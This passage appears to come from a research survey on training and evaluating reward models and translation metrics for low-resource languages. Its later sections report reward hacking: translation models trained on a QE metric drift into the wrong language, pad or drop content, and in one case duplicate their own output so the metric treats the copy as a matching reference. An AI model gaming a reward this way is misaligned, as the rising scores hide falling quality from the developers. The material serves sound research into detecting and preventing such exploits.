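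The way people score translations can make scores depend on length. Under one common WMT scheme, annotators mark errors, and each minor error subtracts one point and each major error five. A 20-word sentence with one minor error loses one point, while a 100-word paragraph with the same error rate loses five. A metric trained on such scores may therefore rate longer texts lower. This has little effect on comparisons between translations of the same source, unless one of them leaves something out. A translation that omits a difficult phrase can't mistranslate it, so a metric that doesn't detect the omission would score the shorter version higher.

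Metrics can also miss unwanted additions. CoDrift, a WMT25 test set, contains translations that start faithfully and then continue with fluent but irrelevant text. CometKiwi and MetricX often scored them highly. WMT25 also used paragraphs of about 100 words, whereas researchers have mostly validated metrics on single sentences. Lavie and colleagues suggest this mismatch as one reason chrF and other simple metrics did unexpectedly well.

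Another possible reason is that some WMT25 systems had trained on these metrics or used them to choose their outputs. When Lavie and colleagues left out the systems that might have done so, COMET-22's average accuracy at ranking systems rose from 0.709 to 0.770 and CometKiwi's from 0.526 to 0.551, while chrF's barely changed.

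## Can a better evaluator be trained for these languages?

Training an evaluator can help, but the evidence is much stronger for translation than for open-ended answers. A translation metric trained on thousands of native speakers' scores outperformed its predecessor in several African languages. General-purpose judges have also improved on multilingual benchmarks without new human labels. However, much of that testing used translated English text, and some gains in Basque shrank or reversed when judges were tested on answers that people had scored.

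Researchers have tried relying on English preference data, training on many languages at once, training on the target language, and breaking each judgment into a checklist.

### Relying on English

The cheapest option is to train a reward model on English preferences and use it in other languages. *Reuse Your Rewards* (2024) argues that a good English answer usually stays good when translated, so a reward model that can judge answers in one language should be able to judge them in others, as long as it understands those languages. CroCo, a method covered later, also uses a reward model trained on English preferences.

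Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, compared this option with training on the target language. They trained some reward models on about 86,000 English preference pairs and others on machine translations of the same pairs into Spanish, Italian, Korean or Chinese. They tested them all on a translated version of RewardBench, the English benchmark on which M-RewardBench is based. The table shows accuracy for the models built on Llama 3.2 3B. The last column excludes the reasoning category (mathematics and programming).

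| Test language | Trained on that language | Trained on English | Gain from English | Gain without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 75.0% | 79.3% | +4.3 | +3.5 |
| Italian | 73.0% | 79.0% | +6.0 | +4.9 |
| Korean | 67.3% | 71.6% | +4.3 | +1.4 |
| Chinese | 65.6% | 70.2% | +4.6 | −2.8 |

Hong and colleagues summarise the advantage of training on English as 3–4%, but most of it comes from the reasoning category. Without reasoning, the average gain falls from 4.8 points to 1.7 with Llama, and from 3.2 to 1.2 with a second base model, Qwen2.5 3B. On ordinary Chinese chat, the English-trained Llama model chose the better answer 54.7% of the time, compared with 68.7% for the Chinese-trained one.

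Hong and colleagues argue that English training works better because it changes the base model less. To measure the change, they fed each reward model the same passage in five languages and compared its hidden states, the vectors with which it represents the text internally. They calculated

share = s₁ / (s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄ + s₅)

where the s values, called singular values, measure how far the five representations spread in each independent direction, and s₁ is the largest. The share is 1 if all five point the same way and 0.2 if they spread evenly. English training kept the share closest to that of the base model, while Korean training raised it most. On this account, training on other languages erases distinctions that the base model had learned.

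The explanation is plausible, but it rests on a pattern across a few models. A high share isn't necessarily harmful, because a judge that represented a passage identically in every language would also give it the same score in each. None of the four languages tested is low-resource, and preserving the base model's knowledge of a language is useful only if it has some. Llama and Qwen were pretrained on plenty of Spanish and Chinese, but probably very little Maasai.

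### How much does the translated benchmark matter?

The comparison uses original English text but machine-translated text in the other languages, so it doesn't show how a reward model trained on preferences originally written in Korean would perform. Translation errors may have been especially harmful in the reasoning category, where a small change can break a program or a formula. The Chinese-trained Llama model scored 86.6% on reasoning in English but only 52.6% in Chinese, close to guessing. The English-trained model scored 79.3% on the same Chinese questions, so errors in the translated test can't fully explain the low score, and training data damaged by translation is a likely cause.

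Pombal, Yoon and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment in *M-Prometheus* that helps separate the effects of translated training data from those of translated tests. They trained several versions of an LLM judge from Qwen2.5 7B. One used only English data. Others added data in French, Portuguese and Chinese, either translated from the English data or written directly in each language by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The last column shows how often the answer a judge picked from 30 candidates beat the model's normal answer, as judged by Llama 3.3 70B.

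| Training data | M-RewardBench (translated) | MM-Eval (mostly untranslated) | Wins for the judge's pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 78.2% | 64.6% | 61.4% |
| English and translated data | 78.2% | 62.8% | 66.5% |
| English and directly written data | 76.9% | 64.8% | 68.7% |

Evaluators trained on translated data scored higher on the translated benchmark, but lower on the other two tests, than those trained on directly written data. The differences are small, but they suggest that familiarity with translated text raises scores on a translated benchmark. That familiarity should have helped the Korean and Chinese reward models in the earlier comparison, so it probably doesn't explain why English did better. The benchmark may still favour English because its questions and preferences originated in English. It also can't test whether an English-trained model would misjudge a question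 that only a Korean speaker would ask.

Hong and colleagues also used their reward models for training. Qwen2.5 7B wrote four answers to each of about 10,000 translated prompts, and a reward model marked the best and worst as a preference pair for DPO. Training with the English reward model raised the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo by up to 9.3 points, with the largest gain in Spanish. It did at least as well as training with the target-language reward models, with a tie in Chinese. GPT-4o judged the comparisons, so no native speaker confirmed the improvement.

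### Training on many languages

Hercule is an early multilingual judge. Its developers translated an English collection of scored answers into German, French, Bengali, Telugu, Urdu and Hindi, and trained a separate model on each. They tested Hercule only on RECON, a benchmark they had built partly by translation. When Pombal and colleagues ran it on MM-Eval, it chose the better answer 49% of the time, about the same as guessing. That test put Hercule at a disadvantage because it was built to score single answers rather than compare two.

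M-Prometheus followed with training data in six languages, including Greek and Hindi. Its 14-billion-parameter version beat GPT-4o on MM-Eval (77.3% to 71.9%) but scored slightly below its own base model on M-RewardBench (79.5% to 80.8%). Neither benchmark predicted well how useful a judge would be for picking answers. The base model's picks won 55% of the time, compared with 64% for M-Prometheus and 65% for a 7-billion-parameter Hercule model that did far worse on both benchmarks.

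The widest attempt so far to train such an evaluator is mR3 (Anugraha, Hung and colleagues, 2025), whose training data covers 72 languages. An mR3 model takes a question, one or two answers and a set of criteria, then writes out its reasoning, followed by a short explanation and a score or choice.

The developers started with more than 3 million examples, including human votes between chatbot answers, exam questions and safety data. The teacher, a large open model called GPT-OSS-120B, wrote reasoning for each example in three ways: with instructions and reasoning in English, with translated instructions and English reasoning, and with both in the target language. The developers kept an example only if the teacher reached the correct verdict all three times. They then removed examples that a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, solved in all five attempts, and kept 100,000 of the rest, favouring the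 hardest.

Very little of that data is in low-resource languages. Classes 0 to 2 of the six-class scale include 21 of the 72 languages but only 33 of the 100,000 examples. Classes 4 and 5 account for about 95% of the examples. The source datasets contained little low-resource text, and the filter probably removed more of it, because the teacher is most likely to fail in its weakest languages.

| Judge | M-RewardBench | MM-Eval | IndoPref |
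|---|---|---|---|
| M-Prometheus 14B | 79.5% | 77.3% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3 14B, without extra training | 88.5% | 84.3% | 73.2% |
| mR3, trained from Qwen3 14B | 89.2% | 86.1% | 74.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, the teacher | 89.1% | 85.0% | 72.2% |

IndoPref consists of Indonesian answer pairs that people labelled. mR3 beats its much larger teacher on all three tests. It also beats M-Prometheus by a wide margin, but most of that lead comes from mR3's newer base model. The extra training added between 0.7 and 1.7 points, compared with about 3 points for the 4-billion-parameter version, so smaller judges seem to benefit more.

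### Results on languages missing from the training data

One of the few results for mR3 in a low-resource language comes from a test of recognising toxic text in Swahili. With English instructions and reasoning, training raised the 14-billion-parameter model's F1 from 62% to 91%. The training data included at most a handful of Swahili examples, so the model must have learned the task mainly through other languages. But Prometheus 2 7B, which was trained only on English data, scored 88% on the same test. If most of the texts were toxic, a judge could score well by calling nearly everything toxic. When mR3 had to follow instructions and reason in Swahili, its score fell to 60%.

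Anugraha and colleagues also asked 20 native speakers of 12 languages to rate the reasoning for factual correctness and logic on a scale from 1 to 3. Three of the languages, Albanian, Javanese and Telugu, were missing from the training data. Training raised the factual rating of target-language reasoning from 1.8 to 2.9 in Albanian and from 1.3 to 2.0 in Javanese. In Telugu the factual rating stayed at 2.5, and the logic rating fell from 2.6 to 2.4. Each of these languages had a single annotator who rated 15 samples, so one person's standards could account for much of the difference.

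The ratings also don't show how often mR3 would have agreed with the speakers about which answer was better, because the speakers judged whether the reasoning was true and coherent and did not choose between answers themselves. The Javanese speaker noticed that the translated criteria often mixed in Indonesian, a related language with far more text available. The same confusion could make a judge accept Indonesian words in a Javanese answer.

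mR3 produced gains when used as a training reward, and not all of them were measured by another judge. Anugraha and colleagues used it to label about 78,000 preference pairs in 69 languages, then trained Qwen3 30B on them with DPO. Accuracy on INCLUDE, a set of exam questions in 44 languages, rose from 65.0% to 68.8%. On open-ended prompts judged by GPT-4.1-mini, the win rate rose from 39.1% to 45.2%. Labels from Nemotron-Multilingual, a 49-billion-parameter judge, produced a higher win rate of 47.0%, even though that judge scored almost 10 points below mR3 on MM-Eval.

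### Training on the target language

In *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge*, Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri (2026) tested whether training in the target language produces a better judge for Basque. They translated 100,000 scored English answers into Basque and Spanish and trained Llama-based judges on them. One base model was Latxa, an existing version of Llama adapted to Basque.

The difference between the two tests, RECON and FLASK, matters more than the choice of model. RECON resembles the training data. GPT-4o wrote each answer in RECON aiming for a given score from 1 to 5, and that target is treated as the correct score. In FLASK, three people scored each answer. The table shows each judge's Pearson correlation with the correct scores in Basque. The trained judges learned from English, Spanish and Basque data together.

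| Judge | RECON | FLASK |
|---|---|---|
| Latxa 8B, before training | 0.460 | 0.213 |
| Latxa 8B, after training | 0.735 | 0.308 |
| Latxa 70B, before training | 0.750 | 0.424 |
| Latxa 70B, after training | 0.831 | 0.336 |
| GPT-5.2, without extra training | 0.700 | 0.606 |

On RECON, the small trained judge did slightly better than GPT-5.2, a much larger commercial model. On FLASK, its correlation was 0.308, about half of GPT-5.2's 0.606. Under the normal model used earlier, these correlations correspond to ordering about 60% and 71% of pairs correctly. Training made the 70-billion-parameter model better on RECON and worse on FLASK, in English and Spanish as well as Basque.

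The exact sizes of these changes are uncertain because the paper's tables are inconsistent. In another table, the 8-billion model's RECON correlation rises from 0.745 to 0.805 with training, a much smaller gain. In a third, the untrained 70-billion model scores 0.372 on FLASK, which would cut its loss in Basque by more than half.

The results most likely split because the judges learned how a GPT model writes a deliberately mediocre answer, which helps on RECON but not with the ordinary mistakes in FLASK. M-Prometheus shows a similar pattern in Basque, where it beat the older, English-only Prometheus 2 on RECON (0.689 against 0.588) but lost to it on FLASK (0.227 against 0.318).

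Zubiaga and colleagues also found that the 70-billion-parameter model gave the top mark to more answers with each round of training. Its correlations fell most for logic and factual accuracy, and rose slightly for conciseness and readability. Both changes are a problem for GRPO, because the model being trained learns nothing from a group of answers with identical marks, and marks that differ may reflect style more than correctness.

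Even the FLASK figures measure agreement with people who scored the original English answers, before those answers were machine-translated into Basque. They therefore don't test agreement with Basque speakers, and a judge that missed unnatural Basque would not score lower.

### Is it the training data or the base model?

The Basque results contradict the case for English less than the averages suggest, because results with English training data varied widely between base models. Across three 8-billion-parameter models, the average RECON correlation in Basque was 0.636 after training on English, 0.724 after training on Basque, and 0.766 after training on all three languages. Latxa reached 0.760 with English data alone, which implies an average of about 0.57 for the other two models. It also beat ordinary Llama trained on translated Basque data, which reached 0.717.

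So English preference data can be enough if the base model already handles the target language well. This fits the condition in *Reuse Your Rewards*, and it would explain why English data worked well for Spanish and Italian, which Llama and Qwen handle well. For a language like Maasai, it suggests that a developer should find or build a base model that handles the language before translating preference data. Building one requires text in the language, which is scarce but less so than preference labels.

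On RECON, judges also did better when the scoring criteria in the test were in English. With English criteria in the test, judges whose training data had also kept the criteria in English reached a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.56 for judges trained on fully translated data. On FLASK, the language of the criteria made little difference to most correlations.

### Training on native speakers' scores

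Translation metrics offer the best test of what human labels can add. AfriCOMET, released in 2024, was trained on human scores from non-African languages. The data for African languages, about 100 to 200 scored translations per language pair, was too small for training, so it was used to tune and test the metric. To compensate, AfriCOMET uses AfroXLM-R, a version of COMET's usual encoder adapted to African languages. The metric worked well overall but gave unreliable scores in languages with very little text, such as Twi and Luo.

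Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected the missing scores in *SSA-COMET*. They used six translation systems, including GPT-4o and Google Translate, to translate 1,500 news sentences into each of 12 African languages. For each language, two bilingual native speakers marked errors and rated each translation from 0 to 100, producing 6,600 scores between them. A smaller test set for Emakhuwa brought the total to more than 63,000 annotations.

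The new metric, SSA-COMET, significantly outperformed AfriCOMET, with the largest gains in low-resource languages such as Twi, Luo and Yoruba. Its average Spearman correlation with human scores was higher than that of GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 and close to that of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best LLM judge tested. Newer judges may do better, but SSA-COMET is far smaller and so cheaper to run, which matters when training requires scores for millions of translations. SSA-COMET used a human reference translation in these comparisons. A separate version, SSA-COMET-QE, works without one, so a developer could use it on new source texts.

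Even with this many scores, the labels weren't good in every language. On 300 translations that both speakers scored, the Spearman correlation between their scores was 0.78 in Kikuyu, 0.52 in Yoruba and 0.11 in Zulu. Zulu translations were generally good, so their narrow range of quality may partly explain the low correlation. Li and colleagues left Zulu, Igbo and Lingala out of the test set because agreement was too low, so the results don't show how well the metric works in those languages.

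They also removed translations that speakers rated in the top fifth but that scored in the bottom fifth on chrF, and the reverse. Some of these were probably annotation mistakes. Others must have been good translations that used different words from the reference, and a learned metric should beat chrF on those. Removing them makes chrF look better, and may help explain why it did about as well as the strongest trained submission on this data at WMT25.

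The speakers rated adequacy, meaning how fully a translation conveys the source. A metric trained on their scores is unlikely to learn to penalise stiff but accurate Yoruba, so a developer who used it as the only reward could end up with a model that produces stiff translations.

### Replacing one score with a checklist

A different approach is to change what the judge has to decide. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as arithmetic. *Verifying the Subjective* (Sha and Zhu, 2026) extends this method to open-ended tasks in low-resource languages by breaking quality down into a checklist.

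Some checklist items are reasoning steps that apply to any task, and others are criteria for the specific task type. A critique model assesses the answer against the checklist and justifies its assessment. The reward combines reasoning quality with a check that the answer stays in the right language, and the model is trained on this reward with GRPO. Sha and Zhu also adjust for length and stabilise reward variance, two known weak points of GRPO.

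The language check guards against the language switching described earlier. The other checklist items are verifiable only in a looser sense, because a critique model has to judge them. For the Swahili sentence about boiling water, one item might be "tells the reader to boil the water before drinking it". A model that confuses *kabla* with *baada* will mark that item incorrectly, just as it would have given the wrong score. The checklist makes the mistake easier for a Swahili speaker to find, but it doesn't improve the model's Swahili.

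More checklist items don't always make the reward more accurate either. Suppose two answers differ on only one of ten items, and the judge gets each item wrong 20% of the time, independently. If the judge scored only the item that differs, the better answer would win 64% of the time, tie 32% and lose 4%, which is 80% accuracy if ties count as half. Adding up all ten items lowers this to about 63%, because mistakes on the other nine can outweigh the one real difference. A long checklist works best when answers differ in many ways, but one model's answers to the same prompt are often similar.

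Sha and Zhu report that reasoning and answer quality improved substantially on seven types of subjective task in 50 low-resource languages, especially where ordinary reward models do badly. They built the test suite themselves, so the result needs confirmation on an independent one, ideally with native speakers choosing between the answers.

### Labels, languages and checks

| Evaluator | Source of training labels | Languages tested | Main check on the result |
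|---|---|---|---|
| English reward model (Hong and colleagues) | Existing English preferences, over half labelled by another reward model | 4, none low-resource | Translated English labels; GPT-4o |
| mR3 | Existing datasets, with reasoning from GPT-OSS-120B | More than 40, mostly with plenty of text | Benchmark labels; 20 native speakers rated the reasoning |
| Basque judges (Zubiaga and colleagues) | Translated scores from GPT models | 3, one low-resource | GPT-4o's target scores; human scores of English originals |
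| SSA-COMET | More than 63,000 scores by native speakers | 10 African languages | Native speakers' scores |
| Checklist rewards (Sha and Zhu) | Checklists and model-written critiques | 50, all low-resource | The researchers' own test suite |

Only SSA-COMET was checked directly against native speakers' scores across several low-resource languages, and it is also the only one that needed many new human labels. At 6,600 scores per language, 50 languages would require 330,000 scores, which would cover only the accuracy of news translations.

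## What happens when a translation model is trained on these scores?

Training on QE scores can improve a translation model, even in some low-resource languages, but it can also ruin the model while the scores keep rising. One model trained on a QE score alone produced 92% of its translations in the wrong language. Adding checks on language and content largely fixed this, and native speakers preferred the repaired model's translations to the original model's. But researchers have mostly tested these checks in languages that the metrics already cover, so the results may not carry over to Maasai or Bhojpuri.

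### How quality can fall while the reward rises

Overoptimisation occurs when further training raises the reward but lowers the quality it is meant to measure. It is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect on English instructions in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Having people rate every new version of a model would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then optimised a language model against each smaller reward model and used the gold model to check whether the answers had actually improved.

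One method was best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. The gold score followed

gold score = d × (α − β × d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the chosen answers have moved from the original model's usual ones. The constant α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how fast the reward's errors eat into the improvement. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back where it started at twice that distance. Reinforcement learning gave a similar rise and fall, with log d in place of the last d.

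Larger reward models and more preference data both improved gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A KL divergence penalty, which GRPO normally includes, had much the same effect as stopping early and did not raise the gold score at a given KL distance, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

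Ordinary random error can't explain the fall. If the reward is quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, then each extra point of reward brings on average

var(quality) / (var(quality) + var(noise)) = r²

points of quality, where r is the correlation between reward and quality. With r = 0.5, only a quarter of the increase is real, but quality still goes up. For quality to go down, the noise must have a different shape, or some kind of bad answer must reliably get a high reward. The translation experiments below found plenty of bad answers with high rewards.

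DPO can also lead to overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement-learning formula to DPO-style methods, using GPT-4's judgments to measure quality.

A shortage of preference data also limits how much optimisation is worth doing. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove for a simplified model that

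gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the spread of quality among answers, K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K is larger than the logarithm, moving further from the original model can't raise the limit and risks overoptimisation. Experiments with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people fitted this pattern closely.

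Cutting the data from 300,000 comparisons to 3,000 lowers the limit by about a fifth if every answer is relevant to every prompt, and by almost half if only one answer in 1,000 is relevant. A reward model trained mostly on English comparisons may be closer to the second case when it scores Maasai, but Aouad and colleagues did not test transfer between languages.

### Early experiments with QE rewards

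He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback*, were among the first to train translation models on QE scores. The model translated each sentence eight times, then trained on the version that a QE metric scored highest. This stage needed no human translations. They tested three QE metrics on two translation models, in a high-resource and a low-resource setting. The low-resource setting covered English–Ukrainian and Ukrainian–Czech, with 200,000 translated sentences for the initial training instead of 2 million. Ukrainian has far more text than Yoruba, so "low-resource" here describes the training data more than the language.

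The QE metrics gave some wrong translations high scores. A correct English translation of a Chinese title, "The rule of drinking Red Label Whisky", scored 2.84. A version that added five tips on sensible drinking scored 5.60, and a German translation scored 4.58. Such errors were rare at first, but each round trained the model on the highest-scoring translations, and in some runs the errors became much more common late in training.

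The worst results came from NLLB-200-1.3B, a model built to translate between 200 languages. The table shows its averages in the low-resource setting. All three metrics compare the translation with a human reference, and BLEURT is a trained metric outside the COMET family.

| NLLB-200-1.3B | COMET | BLEURT | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before QE training | 71.2 | 59.4 | 39.5 |
| After training on QE scores | 73.6 | 41.4 | 20.7 |
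| After training on QE scores with a penalty | 79.3 | 65.9 | 49.8 |

Translation improved from English into Ukrainian but got worse in the other three directions, where many outputs were in the wrong language. From Ukrainian into Czech, BLEURT fell from 61.5 to 29.7. The average COMET score still rose, probably because COMET and the QE metric are closely related and neither detects this error. Llama-2-7B, the other translation model, gained 11 BLEURT points from the same reward in the same setting, so the outcome depends on the model as well as the metric.

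The penalty in the last row is a simple filter that rejects translations in the wrong language, or whose length relative to the source is outside the range that covers the most common half of the training data. It doesn't detect fluent invented content of a normal length. With a different QE metric in the high-resource setting, NLLB's BLEURT score fell slightly both with and without the penalty, and He and colleagues suspect that errors the filter doesn't cover are the cause. They also warn that language detectors are unreliable for languages with extremely little data.

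Training several translation directions together also produced uneven results. In one high-resource run, NLLB's BLEURT score rose from 52.5 to 71.8 for German into English but fell from 74.8 to 74.4 for English into German, although both had the same amount of data. He et al. suggest that training favoured the directions where the reward was easiest to raise. A low-resource language could lose out in the same way if its scores are hard to improve.

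The method is attractive because it needs little data. With the penalty, training on 10,000 untranslated sentences improved Llama-2-7B in the low-resource setting more than continued training on up to 3 million translated sentence pairs mined from the web. Those pairs were probably low quality, as mined data in low-resource languages often is.

### Why a metric can't grade translations it has selected

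*Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag, 2024) studied the problem behind the misleading COMET scores without training a model. It generated 128 translations of each sentence with Gemini 1.0 Pro, used a metric to select one, and compared how other metrics and human raters scored the selected translations.

Choosing the highest-scoring translation favours those that the metric overrates. Suppose a metric has a correlation of 0.5 with quality. Under the normal model used earlier, the highest-scoring of 128 translations will be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average score, but only about 1.3 above the average quality. Grading the chosen translation with the same metric therefore overstates the improvement, because the score includes the metric's errors.

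A second metric helps only if its errors differ from those of the first. Suppose the second metric also has a correlation of 0.5 with quality. If its errors are independent of the first metric's, the selected translations will score 0.65 standard deviations above the second metric's average. If the two metrics have a correlation of 0.8 with each other, the same translations will score 2.1 standard deviations above that average.

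Translations that MetricX-QE selected scored better than Gemini's default translations on MetricX, CometKiwi and xCOMET, but human raters found them significantly worse. The table shows the human error scores in four languages, on a scale from 0 (no errors) to 25. The regional metric is AfriCOMET-QE for Swahili and Hausa, and IndicCOMET for Hindi and Malayalam.

| Target language | Default translation | Selected by MetricX-QE | Selected by a regional metric | Selected by several metrics |
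|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 1.03 | 0.95 | 1.44 | 0.75 |
| Hausa | 1.02 | 1.04 | 1.29 | 0.85 |
| Hindi | 0.95 | 1.09 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| Malayalam | 1.74 | 2.60 | 2.29 | 1.31 |

Metrics developed for these languages didn't solve the problem. In Swahili, translations selected with AfriCOMET-QE were significantly worse than the default translations. Choosing the version with the best average rank across several metrics gave better translations in all four languages, and the improvement was significant in Swahili and Malayalam. Only one person rated each translation, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

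Kovacs and colleagues attribute the benefit of combining metrics to their different biases. In one example, a Chinese seller says that an order has not gone out yet and will ship in the afternoon. MetricX and xCOMET both selected a fluent mistranslation in which the item was out of stock. CometKiwi and COMET-22 gave it low scores, and the combined ranking did not select it.

Thousands of training updates optimise more strongly for a metric than selecting from 128 candidates does, so a developer who trains on one neural metric can't rely on a related one to confirm the result. Human ratings are the best check. Where references exist, chrF can also help because its errors differ from those of neural metrics. The chrF score fell from 57.2 to 49.3 on translations selected using MetricX-QE.

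### How a model got high scores without translating

In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) trained translation models with GRPO on untranslated text alone. For each sentence, the model wrote eight translations, and MetricX scored them from −25 (worst) to 0 without a reference translation. The main experiments used LLaMAX3-8B-Alpaca, a language model extended to more than 100 languages.

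When a translation model was trained with MetricX as the only reward, the share of its outputs in the wrong language rose from 7.67% to 92.43%. MetricX compares the meaning of two texts, and its input doesn't specify which language the user asked for. In one test, the task was to translate an English sentence into Chinese. A Japanese translation scored −3.59, and an English paraphrase scored higher, at −0.66. Repeating the source word for word can get a perfect score.

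Translations with added content could also score well. A Chinese version of the doorbell sentence with invented details about how the company attracted customers scored −3.70, nearly as well as the Japanese version. QE-trained models also made the error of leaving content out.

One unusual exploit depended on how MetricX processes its input. The metric can score a translation with or without a human reference. If a reference is included, it follows the translation in the input. A small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, learned to write its translation twice in every output, so MetricX treated the second copy as a reference that the first matched perfectly. Larger models did not do this, but the example shows that a policy can exploit a metric's input format as well as weaknesses in how it scores language.

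### Adding checks to the reward

WALAR, the method that Liu and colleagues developed in response, combines MetricX with two checks:

reward = −25, if the translation is in the wrong language

reward = MetricX score + 20 × word alignment, otherwise

A language detector called GlotLID, which covers more than 1,600 languages, makes the first decision. Word alignment measures how completely the words of the source and the translation match. An embedding model, which represents each word in context as a vector, finds pairs of words with similar meanings. The score is

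word alignment = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is the share of words in the translation that have a match in the source, and R is the share of source words that have a match in the translation. Added content lowers P and omitted content lowers R.

Suppose a translation has a MetricX score of −3 and both shares are 0.7. Its reward is −3 + 14 = 11. If the model doubles the length with unrelated text, P drops to 0.35 and the alignment score to 0.47, so the reward falls by 4.7 points even if the MetricX score stays at −3.

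Word alignment creates its own loophole, because a word copied from the source matches itself. A translation mostly in the right language could therefore gain points by leaving some words untranslated. To prevent this, WALAR uses another tool, MaskLID, to find passages in a different language, then removes them before computing the alignment.

The table shows what each part contributed, averaged over 1,414 translation directions to and from seven languages, including Swahili. spBLEU counts short sequences of word pieces that the translation shares with a human reference. xCOMET also uses a reference, and translations in the wrong language get the minimum score.

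| Reward for LLaMAX | spBLEU, from the seven languages | xCOMET, from the seven languages | spBLEU, into the seven languages | xCOMET, into the seven languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 15.73 | 65.73 | 18.81 | 69.46 |
| MetricX alone | 1.47 | 0.01 | 3.27 | 0.13 |
| MetricX and language check | 12.38 | 70.84 | 13.71 | 72.95 |
| MetricX, language check and word alignment | 18.11 | 70.25 | 20.87 | 72.43 |

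The language check cut wrong-language output to about 4%. But without word alignment, spBLEU was still lower than before training, even though xCOMET had risen. Over-translation, which Liu and colleagues blame, can't be the whole explanation, because the untrained model's translations were slightly longer (an average of 83 tokens, compared with 79) and still had a higher spBLEU. The human references averaged 62 tokens and WALAR's translations 65.

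Liu and colleagues chose a weight of 20 for word alignment, although the metrics moved in different directions as the weight rose from 0 to 20. spBLEU climbed from 12.88 to 19.71, while MetricX fell from −4.38 to −5.27 and xCOMET from 73.58 to 72.53. They trusted spBLEU because the model had been trained on a neural metric, which might have inflated its MetricX and xCOMET scores. A weight of 5 produced most of the spBLEU gain, raising it to 18.32, and gave the highest xCOMET score. At 25, all three scores were worse than at 20, perhaps because the model had started to exploit the word alignment reward too.

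A comparison with simpler training also hints at metric bias. Liu and colleagues also had LLaMAX write 32 translations of each sentence and trained it on the one with the highest WALAR reward. This achieved 70% of GRPO's average gain in spBLEU but only 36% of its gain in xCOMET. The extra optimisation under GRPO therefore raised the neural score much more than the overlap with human translations. Some of that difference could be real quality that spBLEU misses, such as good paraphrases.

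Native speakers confirmed that WALAR improved translation in at least two language pairs. From English into Kannada, they preferred the WALAR translation in 51% of cases and the original model's in 10%, with ties in the rest. From Azerbaijani into Portuguese, they preferred WALAR's in 42% and the original's in 24%. The Kannada result is more relevant to writing in a low-resource language, since Azerbaijani was only the source language in the other test.

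The starting model limited the gains, because GRPO can only reward translations that the model already produces some of the time. Average spBLEU for translation into Swahili rose from 13.21 to 17.15 with LLaMAX, but only from 1.29 to 3.35 with Qwen3-8B, which could barely write Swahili before training.

### What the checks can miss

The language check depends on the detector's accuracy, and under GRPO a single detection error can outweigh the differences in quality between the other translations in a group. Suppose seven translations have rewards of about 10 and the eighth gets −25. The eighth then has an advantage of −2.65, while the others have about 0.38 each. A one-point difference in quality between two of the seven changes their advantages by only 0.09. The large penalty is useful when the eighth translation is in the wrong language, but if the detector has mistaken good Bhojpuri for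 Hindi, training pushes the model strongly away from a correct translation.

Training also rewards the model for output that the detector labels as the target language. In the arithmetic experiment described earlier, a model inserted repetitive words that made a detector misidentify English. A translation model might likewise learn to overuse words that make a detector label its output as Bhojpuri rather than Hindi. Liu and colleagues used GlotLID both to reward the model and to measure its remaining wrong-language output, so the reported 4% would not include wrong-language translations that GlotLID mislabelled as the target language.

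Neither check would reliably catch a wrong word that is used much like the right one. In the Swahili example from the first section, *baada* (after) replaces *kabla* (before). The sentence is still in Swahili and the right length, and an embedding model may well match *baada* with "before", because words for "before" and "after" appear in similar contexts. The reward would then depend on MetricX to detect the error, which makes the advice dangerous.

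WALAR's training left out target languages that MetricX does not support, and most target languages written without spaces between words. Translation into languages left out of training also improved, which suggests that some of what the model learned applies across languages. But all the test languages came from FLORES-101, a standard set of 101 languages that does not include Maasai or Bhojpuri.

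### Gains in 13 languages from a simpler reward

Compared with the MetricX-only experiment, Garcia-Estrada, Escolano and Fonallosa (2026), in *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT*, report much better results from a reward without a language check. They trained two sizes of NLLB-200 with GRPO, separately for each of 13 target languages, on about 1,000 English sentences. The reward was

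reward = (LaBSE similarity + CometKiwi score) / 2

LaBSE is an encoder that gives similar vectors to sentences with the same meaning in different languages, so a translation that changes the meaning should get a lower similarity. Average chrF++ rose in every language at both sizes, although some gains were too small to matter.

Before training, the researchers tested whether the reward could rank translations of known quality. For 50 sentences per language, they scored the human translation, four increasingly damaged versions of it and a nonsensical one. The table shows how strongly the scores correlated with rank, where 1 is perfect, and the gains in chrF++ after training.

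| Target language | LaBSE alone | CometKiwi alone | Both | Gain, 600M model | Gain, 1.3B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional Chinese | 0.892 | 0.866 | 0.885 | +3.94 | +5.03 |
| Tibetan | 0.890 | 0.119 | 0.872 | +3.01 | +1.33 |
| Basque | 0.895 | 0.947 | 0.947 | +2.44 | +2.57 |
| Swahili | 0.904 | 0.948 | 0.945 | +1.94 | +2.30 |
| Yoruba | 0.942 | 0.813 | 0.929 | +0.93 | +0.12 |
| Arabic | 0.923 | 0.937 | 0.964 | +0.08 | +0.68 |

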